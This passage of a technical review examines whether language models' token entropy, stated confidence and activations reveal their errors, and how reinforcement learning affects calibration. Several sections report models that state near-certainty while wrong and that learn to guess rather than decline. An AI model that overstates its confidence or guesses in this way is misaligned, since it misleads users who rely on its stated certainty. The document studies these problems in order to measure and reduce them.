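Entropy can fall for both right and wrong answers. Suppose, for example, that half the questions in a test are easy, and the model gives the correct next step a probability of 1. The model can't tell the other questions apart, but the correct next step is addition in 80% of them and subtraction in 20%. Pretraining favours accurate probabilities, so on these questions the model gives addition a probability of 0.8 and subtraction 0.2, which has an entropy of 0.500 nats.

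Now train the model with a right-or-wrong reward. If it adds with probability q, its chance of being right on these questions is

0.8q + 0.2(1 − q) = 0.2 + 0.6q

This is highest at q = 1, so training pushes the model towards adding every time.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy on easy questions (nats) | 0 | 0 |
| Entropy on ambiguous questions (nats) | 0.500 | 0 |
| Accuracy on all questions | 84% | 90% |
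| AUROC of entropy | 0.80 | 0.50 |

The model is now right more often, but its entropy no longer indicates that it might be wrong when it should have subtracted. In this example, always taking the most probable token would have given the same 90% accuracy without any training, while keeping the original probabilities available. Real reinforcement learning also improves how models reason, in addition to sharpening their probabilities.

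Other rewards do encourage a model to express uncertainty. One, described in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026), subtracts the squared error of the model's stated confidence from the reward for correctness, though it targets that stated confidence rather than token entropy.

### Evidence that the gap narrows

Ma, Wen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. When all scores are this close to the maximum, they can differ less between right and wrong answers. The paper defines confidence as the probability of the whole response, but values this high make more sense as an average per token. If so, the average negative log-likelihood fell from about 0.13 to 0.02 nats per token.

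Jin and colleagues found that, before GRPO training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B generally gave its correct responses a higher average log probability per token than its incorrect ones. After training, both averages had risen and the gap between them had narrowed. Adding a small bonus for high entropy during training made both changes smaller, while penalising entropy made them larger. Because the researchers varied the training incentive for entropy, these results are useful evidence that the loss of entropy contributes to the narrowing.

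Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, used within-question AUROC to measure how well perplexity separates correct from incorrect responses to the same question. Perplexity ranks responses in the same order as average negative log-likelihood. The AUROC fell during GRPO training even as accuracy rose. The final 7B model's AUROC on AIME 2025 was 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

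They also offer a mathematical explanation. For a fixed set of sampled responses, and to a first approximation, GRPO tries to increase the average of

(ℓ₁ − ℓ₂)(R₁ − R₂)

over pairs of responses to the same question, where ℓ is a response's average log probability per token and R is its reward. When one response is right and the other wrong, this is the gap by which the right one has the higher log probability. AUROC depends only on how many gaps are positive, while the average also depends on their size. Suppose three pairs have gaps of 0.1, 0.1 and −0.1, and training changes them to 1.0, −0.1 and −0.1. The average gap rises from 0.03 to 0.27, but the AUROC falls from 2/3 to 1/3.

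The argument shows that GRPO can lower the AUROC, but not that it always will. Taken alone, it also suggests that the average gap should widen, but Jin and colleagues found that it narrowed. One likely reason is that the model generates new responses after each update, and wrong responses that have become improbable rarely appear again. The wrong responses that remain are mostly ones in which the model is still confident.

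In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) provide evidence that entropy still tracks correctness after reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six reinforcement learning methods, then compared the entropy of right and wrong responses to the same questions. Wrong responses had higher entropy on average in all 12 combinations of model and method, and the 95% confidence interval ruled out equal entropy in 10. The two exceptions both came from GTPO, a method that drove entropy close to zero early in training.

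This is compatible with an AUROC of 0.54, because a difference in averages can survive training and still be too small to help choose an answer. Yu and colleagues also trained on only 8,000 problems, ran each method once, and used 40 to 57 questions in each comparison.

### Does informative entropy emerge from post-training?

Sharma and Chopra compared different models and reached a more optimistic conclusion. They measured mean entropy over a first attempt of up to 8,192 tokens. On GPQA-Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 0.242 bits on correct answers and 0.255 on incorrect ones, a difference that was not significant (p = 0.230). GPT-OSS and Qwen3 models showed much larger differences between correct and incorrect answers.

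The table gives these as effect sizes (the difference between the two averages divided by the standard deviation within each group). Brackets show the approximate number of wrong answers, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 1.95 (9) | 1.82 (12) | 0.72 (85) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 1.72 (4) | 0.66 (7) | 0.82 (57) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.56 (4) | 1.89 (6) | 0.73 (75) |
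| Llama 3.3 70B | – | – | 0.19 |

Sharma and Chopra attribute the contrast to reinforcement learning, which modern reasoning models receive and which, they say, Llama did not. But the largest effects come from the AIME sets, which have only 30 problems each, and some of these effects depend on four wrong answers. The effect of 1.89 for GPT-OSS-20B may be a misprint, because the published averages and standard deviations give about 1.3.

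GPQA-Diamond is the only test that all four models took. If the entropies roughly follow bell curves, the other three models' effect sizes of 0.72 to 0.82 correspond to AUROCs of about 0.69 to 0.72, while Llama's corresponds to about 0.55. The gap is real but much smaller than the AIME results suggest. Llama's p-value implies a 95% confidence interval for its effect size from about −0.1 to 0.5, so its entropy could still carry a modest signal.

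Comparing different model families cannot isolate the effect of post-training, because the models also differ in size, design, pretraining data and response length. As in the AIME studies of reasoning models, truncation may widen the gap, because a response cut off at 8,192 tokens is probably both wrong and high in entropy. Llama's shorter answers would rarely reach that limit.

Earlier results also show that entropy can be informative in models that are not reasoning models. In Memoli Buffa and Del Corro's data, Llama-3.1-8B's mean entropy predicted errors fairly well on GSM8K, but not on harder problems. Conversely, GPT-OSS-20B is a reasoning model, but its entropy was near chance at separating correct from incorrect answers to the same question in Zhou and colleagues' comparison. The effects described here may therefore largely reflect which questions were hard.

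### One model trained in three ways

Li, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, ran a better-controlled comparison. They started with a single instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and trained three copies on the same mixture of problems:

- One copy learned from correct solutions written by a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model (supervised fine-tuning).
- One wrote its own solutions and learned to match the larger model's probabilities for each token (distillation).
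- One used GRPO with right-or-wrong rewards (reinforcement learning).

They measured confidence using self-certainty over the 20 most likely tokens, rather than entropy. For confidence before reasoning, they calculated self-certainty from the first token alone and tested whether it was higher on problems the model went on to solve by majority vote. For confidence after reasoning, they averaged self-certainty over each complete response and held a vote among only the most confident 10% of responses. The results below are averages over AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC 2023 and MATH-500.

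| Training | AUROC before reasoning | Majority vote of all responses | Vote of the most confident 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 0.594 | 46.2% | 46.4% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.526 | 59.8% | 54.4% |
| Distillation | 0.644 | 58.5% | 53.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.320 | 57.4% | 62.8% |

After reinforcement learning, the model's confidence before reasoning was worse than chance at predicting which problems it would solve. On MATH-500, by far the largest test set, the AUROC was 0.255. Reversing the score would raise the AUROC to 0.745, but only someone with graded answers would know to reverse it.

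Yet the same model's confidence after reasoning was the most useful of the four for choosing answers. Over half of the 5.4-point gain came from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 29.3% to 40.7%, or about three more problems out of 30. Accuracy also rose by 3.5 points on MATH-500 but did not improve on AMC 2023.

The two results are compatible because the first-token score depends only on the question, while the final vote compares answers to the same question. Zhou and colleagues likewise found that the signal for choosing between answers appeared late in the response. Li, Du and colleagues found that, on AIME 2024, the reinforcement learning model's confidence was about the same at the start of right and wrong responses, but diverged quickly once the model had committed to an approach.

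The other models followed different patterns. After supervised fine-tuning, correct responses had higher confidence through most of the trace, which made the score useful for stopping weak attempts early. After distillation, correct responses were more confident at first but incorrect ones were more confident later, so averaging over the whole response mixed a helpful early signal with a misleading late one.

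Restricting the score to the last 40% of each response raised the reinforcement learning model's result from 62.8% to 63.3%. Using only the first 60% raised the distilled model's result from 53.5% to 55.0%, which was still below what it achieved with ordinary majority voting. Li, Du and colleagues chose these ranges by looking at AIME 2024, which was also one of the four tests, so the improvements may be slightly overstated.

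Differences in measures and training may explain why Li, Du and colleagues found a useful signal late in the response, while Wang, Lou and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.54 after GRPO. Wang, Lou and colleagues used perplexity, while Li, Du and colleagues used self-certainty, which separated right from wrong answers better than entropy did in Zhou and colleagues' data. Li, Du and colleagues also included a small entropy bonus in training, with the same coefficient (0.001) as one of the bonuses that reduced the narrowing for Jin and colleagues. Li, Du and colleagues' result shows that a useful late signal can remain after some reinforcement learning, but mean token entropy might not have worked as well.

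### The cost of preserving the signal

A common safeguard is a KL penalty, which penalises the model for moving away from its original token probabilities, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In *CARE-RFT* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026), the penalty kept calibration close to the original level but removed about half of the improvement in mathematics.

The paper proposes a softer penalty that compares the trained model with a mixture of itself (80%) and the original model (20%). Suppose training raises a token's probability from 0.001 to 0.9. In the ordinary penalty, the term for that token is ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8. In the softer one, it is ln(0.9/0.7202), or about 0.22, which is just under its upper limit of ln(1/0.8). The model can therefore adopt a new, successful line of reasoning with little penalty.

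CAPO, a method from Wang, Lou and colleagues, gives the most weight to pairs of correct and incorrect responses in which the incorrect one has the higher probability. It also ignores correct responses that had a very low probability under the original model, since these may be lucky guesses, and incorrect responses that had a very high probability under it, since these may be nearly right.

| Method, compared with plain GRPO | Model | Accuracy | Effect on confidence or entropy |
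|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH: 61.0% to 51.0% | Calibration error: 0.210 to 0.125 |
| Softer penalty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH: 61.0% to 60.0% | Calibration error: 0.210 to 0.132 |
| KL penalty | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH: 72.4% to 60.2% | Calibration error: 0.145 to 0.095 |
| Softer penalty | Qwen2.5-7B | MATH: 72.4% to 69.9% | Calibration error: 0.145 to 0.086 |
| CAPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Similar or better | AUROC on AIME 2025: 0.54 to 0.79 |
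| Adaptive entropy bonus | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Five mathematics tests: 45.0% to 45.4%; coding: 12.4% to 6.3% | Final entropy: 0.018 to 0.309 |

CAPO's result is the most relevant here because it measures how well a score based on token probabilities ranks answers to the same question. *CARE-RFT* instead calculates calibration error from how often ten sampled answers agreed with each other on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. Plain GRPO cut the 3B model's accuracy on that test from 48.9% to 35.0%, which alone would raise the calibration error if the model's answers agreed as often as before.

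The last row of the table comes from Jin and colleagues, who increased the entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its original level. Their model did as well in mathematics as with plain GRPO, so most of the improvement from training does not depend on entropy collapse. But its coding score was only half as high as with plain GRPO. Higher entropy is also not necessarily more informative about whether an answer is correct.

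Other methods have lost more accuracy. Wang, Lou and colleagues found that SimKO, an earlier attempt to limit overconfidence, scored about 12 points below GRPO on AMC 2023 and 7.7 points below it on AIME 2024. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) trains a model so that its correct responses cluster around one meaning while its incorrect ones stay scattered, which is meant to preserve agreement between answers as a signal of correctness.

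### Different starting points

Studies disagree about whether post-training creates or destroys the link between entropy and correctness, partly because they use different baselines. Jin et al. and Wang, Lou et al. started from a pretrained model that had not had instruction tuning, the post-training that teaches a model to follow requests. Sharma and Chopra compared reasoning models with a model that had already been instruction-tuned.

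Instruction tuning may be partly responsible when entropy tracks correctness poorly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) reports that nearly all the pretrained models it tested were well calibrated over the meanings of their answers when they answered immediately, and that later training could break this calibration. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7% across six models, but calibration error rose by 13.1%. Post-training could therefore have caused Llama's weak signal, and reinforcement learning for reasoning might later reverse some of that effect.

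The results of Li, Du and colleagues give that idea some support. Choosing the most confident responses gained only 0.2 points for their original instruction-tuned model but 5.4 points after reinforcement learning. However, the same training made the signal at the first token worse by reversing its direction.

*Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) compares supervised fine-tuning with GRPO on the same base models. GRPO raised accuracy more but left the models overconfident, while supervised fine-tuning gave much better calibration. Calibration results can't settle whether entropy tracks correctness, because an overconfident model can still usually be more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones.

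The evidence that plain GRPO weakens the link between entropy and correctness is stronger than the evidence that post-training creates it, because it comes from tracking the same models through training. But GRPO does not destroy the link, since wrong responses still had higher entropy in Yu and colleagues' experiments, and CAPO greatly improved the ranking without losing accuracy. A more decisive test would track one model from pretraining through instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, measuring at each stage how well its token entropy ranks different questions and different answers to the same question.

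## What flat entropy shows about what a model knows

Training can make a model more accurate while flattening its entropy, so entropy and knowledge can come apart. Yet flat entropy seems to say something about knowledge. In Gamal Eldin's physics experiment, the 70B model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% while its mean entropy rose by only 0.011 nats. It is tempting to conclude that the model did not know that it did not know. That conclusion needs three premises:

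1. Token entropy expresses the model's confidence in its answer.
2. If confidence does not fall on harder problems, the model has not detected the difficulty.
3. If a sign of difficulty is absent from the output, it is absent from the model.

### Confidence in what?

Token entropy can rise because an answer can be phrased in several ways, because a question has several good answers, or because the model is uncertain about what is true. Only the last is associated with a risk of error. The cases below are invented, and the entropies are in nats. The third column gives the semantic entropy, which is the entropy over distinct answers, counting different wordings of the same answer as one.

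| Case | Token entropy where the responses diverge | Semantic entropy | Chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes "Paris" or "It is Paris" with equal probability | 0.693 | 0 | 0% |
| Asked for a prime below 20, gives any of the eight with equal probability | 2.079 | 2.079 | 0% |
| Gives one of two dates with equal probability, and one is right | 0.693 | 0.693 | 50% |
| Always gives the same wrong date | 0 | 0 | 100% |

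Grouping answers by meaning removes uncertainty about wording from the entropy, but it can't distinguish a question with many good answers from one that is hard for the model. Entropy also fails to detect mistakes the model makes consistently, whether or not the answers are grouped.

*Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) contains an example in which entropy was higher at a harmless choice of wording than at a mistake. A Llama model had to track football players through a series of swaps. At one point it wrote that Claire was now "left midfielder", giving "left" a probability of 0.773 and the correct word, "right", 0.222. The entropy at that token was about 0.56 nats. Later it began its last sentence with "At", which had a probability of 0.252, ahead of "After" (0.222) and "Now" (0.173). Those three words alone contribute 0.98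 nats to the entropy at that token, but all of them led to the same final answer.

### A wrong proof, copied perfectly

Suppose a user asks a model to copy out the well-known false proof that 2 = 1, which divides by a − b after assuming that a = b. A competent model will give almost every token a probability near 1, so mean entropy will be close to zero even though the text ends in a false statement. If the user then asks whether the proof is valid, the same model may answer "No" with equally low entropy. Low entropy during copying means that the model is nearly certain which token comes next, not that it is confident in what the text states. Otherwise, the model would be nearly certain both that 2 = 1 and that the proof of it fails.

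A model asked to solve a new problem can also reproduce a familiar derivation without being told to copy it. Given a planet under gravity that weakens as r^−2.5, it might write out the textbook solution for r^−2, which it has seen thousands of times. Every line would be as predictable as in the copied proof. One model might spot the wrong exponent as soon as someone asked it to check, while another might still miss it, even if the entropy of the derivation was identical for both.

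Entropy can still be evidence of confidence in the thought experiment. At the token where the model writes the exponent, the probabilities of 2 and 2.5 bear on whether it has taken in the altered law. But that token has little effect on an average over hundreds, and once the model has written the wrong exponent, it can derive the rest from it confidently.

### From token probabilities to degrees of belief

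A credence is a degree of confidence in a proposition. In *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, Keeling and Street (2024) ask whether researchers can infer credences from a model's output. The model assigns probabilities to tokens rather than propositions, so researchers need a rule that connects token probabilities to credences.

They consider three rules for yes-or-no questions. Suppose a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.55, a synonym such as "absolutely" 0.15, "No" 0.20, "Probably" 0.08 and something irrelevant 0.02.

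- The probability of "Yes" alone gives a credence of 0.55.
- Adding its synonyms gives 0.70.
- Dividing that by the total for all affirmations and denials gives 0.70 / 0.90, or 0.78.

Keeling and Street reject all three rules. Even the last one leaves out "Probably", which also expresses an attitude to the proposition, and there is no obvious way to combine a 0.08 chance of writing "Probably" with the degree of confidence the word conveys. Rewording the question can also change all of these probabilities.

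Sampling settings add another distortion. Keeling and Street suggest that a temperature of 1 with no tokens excluded is the least arbitrary choice, because it matches the distribution the model learned in training. Gamal Eldin's main physics runs used a temperature of 0.1. Keeling and Street conclude that language models plausibly have credences, but that the evidence is inconclusive and current methods might fail to measure credences even if they exist.

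*Are Language Models Rational?* by Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) is more optimistic about some models. They distinguish believing from carrying information. Tracks in the snow, for example, carry information about the local wildlife, but the snow has no beliefs about it. A belief, they argue, is a state that is defective if it is false. The internal states of a purely pretrained model do not meet that condition, because their function is to help predict text, whether or not the text is true. Post-training that rewards truthful answers can give those states a new function, and they may then count as beliefs. For such models, they propose a measure of credence based on next-token probabilities.

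This proposal is in some tension with the evidence on reinforcement learning. Rewarding a model for right answers arguably strengthens the case for calling its states beliefs, but it can also push token probabilities towards 0 and 1, which makes them a worse guide to how strong those beliefs are.

A model's degrees of belief should also be consistent with one another. If a model puts the chance that a share price rises at 60% and the chance that it doesn't at 55%, someone can sell it a ticket on each outcome, each paying $1 if that outcome occurs, for $1.15 in total. Only one ticket pays out, so the seller is guaranteed a profit of 15 cents, which is called a Dutch book. In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) calculated the largest guaranteed profit available against models' forecasts of stock returns. They found substantial incoherence, which irrelevant details in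 the prompt could increase tenfold. In *Exploring the Potential for Large Language Models to Demonstrate Rational Probabilistic Beliefs*, Freedman and Toni (2025) likewise concluded that the models they tested could not represent probabilistic beliefs coherently.

The models' incoherence may be a matter of degree. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the models' probabilities were rarely exactly coherent but generally needed only modest adjustment to become so. People's probability judgments are often incoherent too, and we still attribute beliefs to them.

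Without settling any of this, we can still ask whether a model detects its own errors, in the sense that it contains information about them that it or someone else could use.

### Five samples and four answers

Flat entropy is evidence that a model failed to detect difficulty only if other signals stayed flat too. Response length often changes with difficulty, since models tend to write more on harder problems. How consistently a model gives the same answer when asked again often changes too.

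Semantic entropy measures this in three steps: sample several responses, group them by meaning, and compute the entropy of the groups' shares. In *Can Small Language Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Mudgal (2026) applied it to models with under 3 billion parameters. A Qwen model with half a billion parameters faced a four-option question about how a passage continues, to which the right answer was B. In five attempts it answered D, A, B, D and C. D's share is 0.4 and each of the others has 0.2, so

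H = −0.4 log₂ 0.4 − 3 × 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.529 + 1.393 = 1.922 bits

or 1.33 nats. This is the highest value that five samples can produce with four options. Yet Mudgal gives the token entropy of the model's ordinary response, "D", as 0.000 bits, and explains the contrast by saying that the model was confident about the token but not about the answer.

That explanation cannot be right for a one-letter response, because the token is the answer. If the entropy rounds to 0.000 bits, the other tokens have a combined probability of about 0.003% at most. Mudgal sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours the leading token even more, and with a top-p of 0.95, which keeps only the smallest set of likely tokens whose probabilities reach 95% in total. D would have reached that threshold on its own, so all five samples would have been D.

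When a model reasons before it answers, its token entropy can be near zero while its semantic entropy is high. Suppose it chooses between four methods with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.2, each method leads to a different letter, and the rest of a 300-token response follows with certainty. The preceding text determines the letter by the time the model writes it, so the entropy of that token is zero. Mean entropy per token is 1.922 / 300, or about 0.006 bits. A new sample may start with a different method and end with a different letter, so semantic entropy is still 1.922 bits.

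This cannot reconcile the published figures, because the responses had at most 128 tokens. By the chain rule, the expected sum of the token entropies is at least the entropy of the answer, so the mean entropy per token would have to average at least 1.922 / 128, or 0.015 bits. The two measurements probably came from different prompts or settings, or the software recorded the wrong probabilities.

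The accuracy results also suggest that the model's answers varied more than an entropy of zero allows. On the same set of questions, the Qwen model scored 24% in ordinary use and 42% under a rule that could change a response only by ending it early. Ending a response early can change which answer the scoring program extracts, so the difference is not conclusive. But Mudgal's broader finding, that mean token entropy was near zero in 32 of 35 combinations of models and datasets, needs checking before anyone relies on it.

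Semantic entropy may still be useful. Mudgal sent questions with high semantic entropy to a larger model, which raised accuracy from 24% to 62% on the set that included the example. Part of that gain comes from using a better model. With another pair of models, 80% of the questions in this set went to the larger one, so forwarding questions at random would also have helped. A comparison with random forwarding would show how much semantic entropy contributed.

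Semantic entropy detects answers that vary between samples, so it misses wrong answers that a model gives consistently. Gemma3-1B gave wrong answers so consistently that its semantic entropy was near zero on every dataset, and forwarding did not help. In van Buuren's reading experiment, GPT-4o-mini was consistently wrong on 41 questions. A model that applied the textbook law of gravity to every altered problem would fail in the same way, and its semantic entropy would be as flat as its token entropy.

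### Asking the model how sure it is

The simplest alternative is to ask the model for a probability. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but their accuracy was 79%.

One set, LifeEval, varies difficulty while keeping the type of question the same. Each question gives the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model guesses the age at death and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The correlation between stated and actual probability averaged 0.94 for five reasoning models and 0.48 for the other six.

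Confidence can correlate strongly with success and still be far from the actual success rate. When a guess had to be within one year, average confidence across all the models was 34.2% and the success rate was 9.6%. When it had to be within 20 years, confidence was 80.5% and the success rate was 92.0%. The success rate rose by 82 points, while confidence rose by 46. Overconfidence grew with difficulty, as it does in people.

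The last column below shows how quickly it grew. A figure of 10 points would roughly mean that confidence did not fall as the questions got harder.

| Models | Average confidence | Actual success rate | Added overconfidence per 10-point rise in difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five reasoning models | 53.5% | 54.2% | 1.7 points |
| Six other models | 66.5% | 52.8% | 7.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 72.0% | 53.5% | 8.7 points |
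| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.9% | 48.4% | 9.4 points |

Gamal Eldin tested both of these Llama models, and their stated confidence changed almost as little with difficulty as their entropy did. This gives some support to the view that these models register difficulty poorly. The reasoning models did much better, so the result does not apply to language models in general.

However, LifeEval is an easy test of self-knowledge because each question's difficulty is clear from its wording. Guessing within one year is obviously harder than guessing within 20, whereas a physics problem with one altered exponent contains no such clue to its difficulty.

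Stated confidence can be almost flat on mathematics too. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* tested a version of Qwen3-8B, trained by reinforcement learning with a reward for accurate confidence, on two sets of problems. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder set, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The paper traces this to habits the model had before that training. Qwen3-8B and two other models gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their responses, including wrong ones. Reinforcement learning can only reward outputs the model produces, so it could rarely reinforce low confidence values. An extra round of supervised fine-tuning, with examples spread evenly over the confidence scale, largely fixed the problem. Across eight sets of mathematics problems, the correlation between average confidence and accuracy rose from 0.77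 to 0.96. On eight sets of other questions, which the training did not cover, it rose from 0.51 to 0.73.

The improvement after fine-tuning suggests that the model's flat confidence was due in large part to how it reported confidence, rather than to a failure to detect harder problems. It does not prove this, because the fine-tuning may have taught the model to detect difficulty, not just to report difficulty it could already detect.

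Training can also lower a model's confidence without making it much better at identifying its mistakes. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trained models to state their confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training target for the first estimate was the share of attempts at the question that succeeded, and the target for the second was whether the particular answer was right. All the training problems were mathematical, so GPQA's science questions tested whether the skill carried over.

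| Stated confidence on GPQA | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B model, rewarded only for right answers | 38.6% | 0.609 | 0.503 |
| 7B model, also rewarded for accurate confidence | 38.2% | 0.093 | 0.585 |
| 30B model, rewarded only for right answers | 59.9% | 0.400 | 0.503 |
| 30B model, also rewarded for accurate confidence | 58.0% | 0.025 | 0.731 |

When rewarded only for right answers, both models reported near-certainty in every answer. The added reward removed most of the overconfidence in both, but only the larger model became reasonably good at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Across the unfamiliar datasets, reasoning moved the 7B model's confidence slightly in the right direction. Between the first estimate and the second, confidence rose by an average of 5.0 points when the answer was right and fell by an average of 3.6 points when it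 was wrong.

### What the activations contain

A model's activations might reveal an error even when neither its entropy nor its stated confidence does. Researchers can test this by training a probe to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. The result applies to novel tasks only if the probe also works on tasks unlike those it was trained on.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) compared a probe with several other signals. They trained Qwen2.5-7B by reinforcement learning on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from different paragraphs. They removed some of the necessary paragraphs so that the model often lacked information, then tested each signal on similar questions and on six other datasets covering mathematics, science, trivia and common sense.

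| Signal | AUROC, HotpotQA | AUROC, other datasets | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Calibration error, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Linear probe on the last layer | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.10 | 0.38 |
| Separate language model trained to judge the answers | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| Average probability of the answer's tokens | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
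| Stated confidence of a second model, also rewarded for accurate confidence | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

The probe was barely better than guessing, even on familiar questions, and the probability of the answer's tokens did better in both settings. In this case, the output contained more usable information about errors than the probe could extract from inside the model. Damani and colleagues note that the answer's probability is inflated because the model usually commits to an answer while reasoning. That explains why the probability was poorly calibrated, but it still ranked the answers on HotpotQA better than the other four measures did.

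A failed probe is only weak evidence that a model lacks the information. This probe could only compute a weighted sum of the values in a single layer, so it would miss information stored in another layer or in a more complicated form. The last row of the table doesn't resolve the question either, because it describes a model with different training.

On Mondorf and colleagues' altered problems, the model's activations predicted errors fairly well, while entropy predicted them at close to chance. However, the activation method would not work on a new kind of problem. Bulut's probe detected which problems were hard, but not which attempts at them were bad.

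Another way to look beyond the ordinary output is to add small amounts of noise to the numerical representation of the text and measure how far each token's probability moves. When Wen and colleagues did this with the football puzzle, the probability of "At" barely moved, while that of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696. They then took 300 responses containing a mistake and checked whether the first wrong step was among the 10% of steps that a method ranked as most uncertain. Averaged over three models and two kinds of problem, it was 19% of the time when steps were ranked by their highest token entropy, 15% when ranked by mean entropy, and 39% when ranked by the best version of the noise test, compared with 10% for guessing. The noise test needs no examples of correct solutions, which makes it more promising for new problems, but even its best version missed most of the mistakes.

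How well probes transfer also depends on what they predict. In a 2026 post on the AI Alignment Forum, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues tested probes on several properties of reasoning traces. Probes trained on various non-mathematical tasks could predict whether Qwen3-32B was about to stop reasoning on mathematical puzzles, with AUROCs above 0.90. GPT-5.2, given the same traces, did worse than chance by the post's main measure. Most methods scored near chance at detecting responses that reached an atypical answer to their question, a task closer to detecting mistakes. Ivanova and colleagues say the signal may be too subtle for current methods or may not exist.

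The evidence shows that a model can contain information about its correctness that its output entropy doesn't reflect. It is much weaker on whether models contain a general error signal that works on unfamiliar problems.

### Holding information, reporting it and acting on it

Even a successful probe would only partly answer the main question, because "knowing that it does not know" could mean several things. A model might hold information about its errors that only a researcher's classifier can read. It might instead report that information when someone asks how sure it is, or act on it by checking its work, looking something up or declining to answer.

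These abilities can occur separately. A model can report 10% confidence and still give the answer, or take longer on a hard problem and then report certainty. The experiment by Kumaran and colleagues is unusual because it links two of them. Changing internal signals related to confidence changed how often Gemma 3 27B declined to answer, which is evidence that the model used those signals rather than merely containing them.

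If training gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 on average, while declining to answer scores 0. A model trained this way therefore learns to guess even if it has good information about its chances of being right.

Damani and colleagues changed the reward by subtracting the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose a model is right 60% of the time. If it always claims to be certain, its average reward is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−1), or 0.20. If it states 60%, the average is 0.6 × (1 − 0.16) + 0.4 × (0 − 0.36), or 0.36, so the new reward encourages accurate reports of uncertainty. But it still favors guessing over declining, because a model that accurately states a probability p gets p² on average, while one that declines with a confidence of zero gets zero.

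### How often current models guess

The strongest models of late 2026 differ greatly in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis runs AA-Omniscience, a factual knowledge test that lets models decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers a model gives as a share of all the questions it doesn't answer correctly, including those it declines. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (Artificial Analysis, November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (Artificial Analysis, October 2026) gives 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

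These rates leave out the questions a model got right, so a high rate does not necessarily mean many wrong answers. A model that answered 90% of questions correctly and guessed on 59% of the rest would be wrong on about 6% of all questions. A model that answered 40% correctly and guessed on 11% of the rest would be wrong on about 7%.

The rates measure models' behavior, so they are only indirect evidence of whether models can detect their own errors. A model that declined every question would have a rate of zero even if it could not distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. A low rate is good evidence of this ability only if the model also rarely declines questions it would have answered correctly, which the rate does not measure. A model with a rate of 59% may have fairly good information about its errors but still guess because its training rewarded guessing.

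AA-Omniscience also tests recall, where failing to retrieve a fact can give the model some sign that it doesn't have the answer. A problem with an altered law of physics may give no such sign, because the familiar method still produces an answer, though a wrong one. A model that rarely guesses about obscure facts could therefore still apply the usual law to the altered problem with complete confidence.
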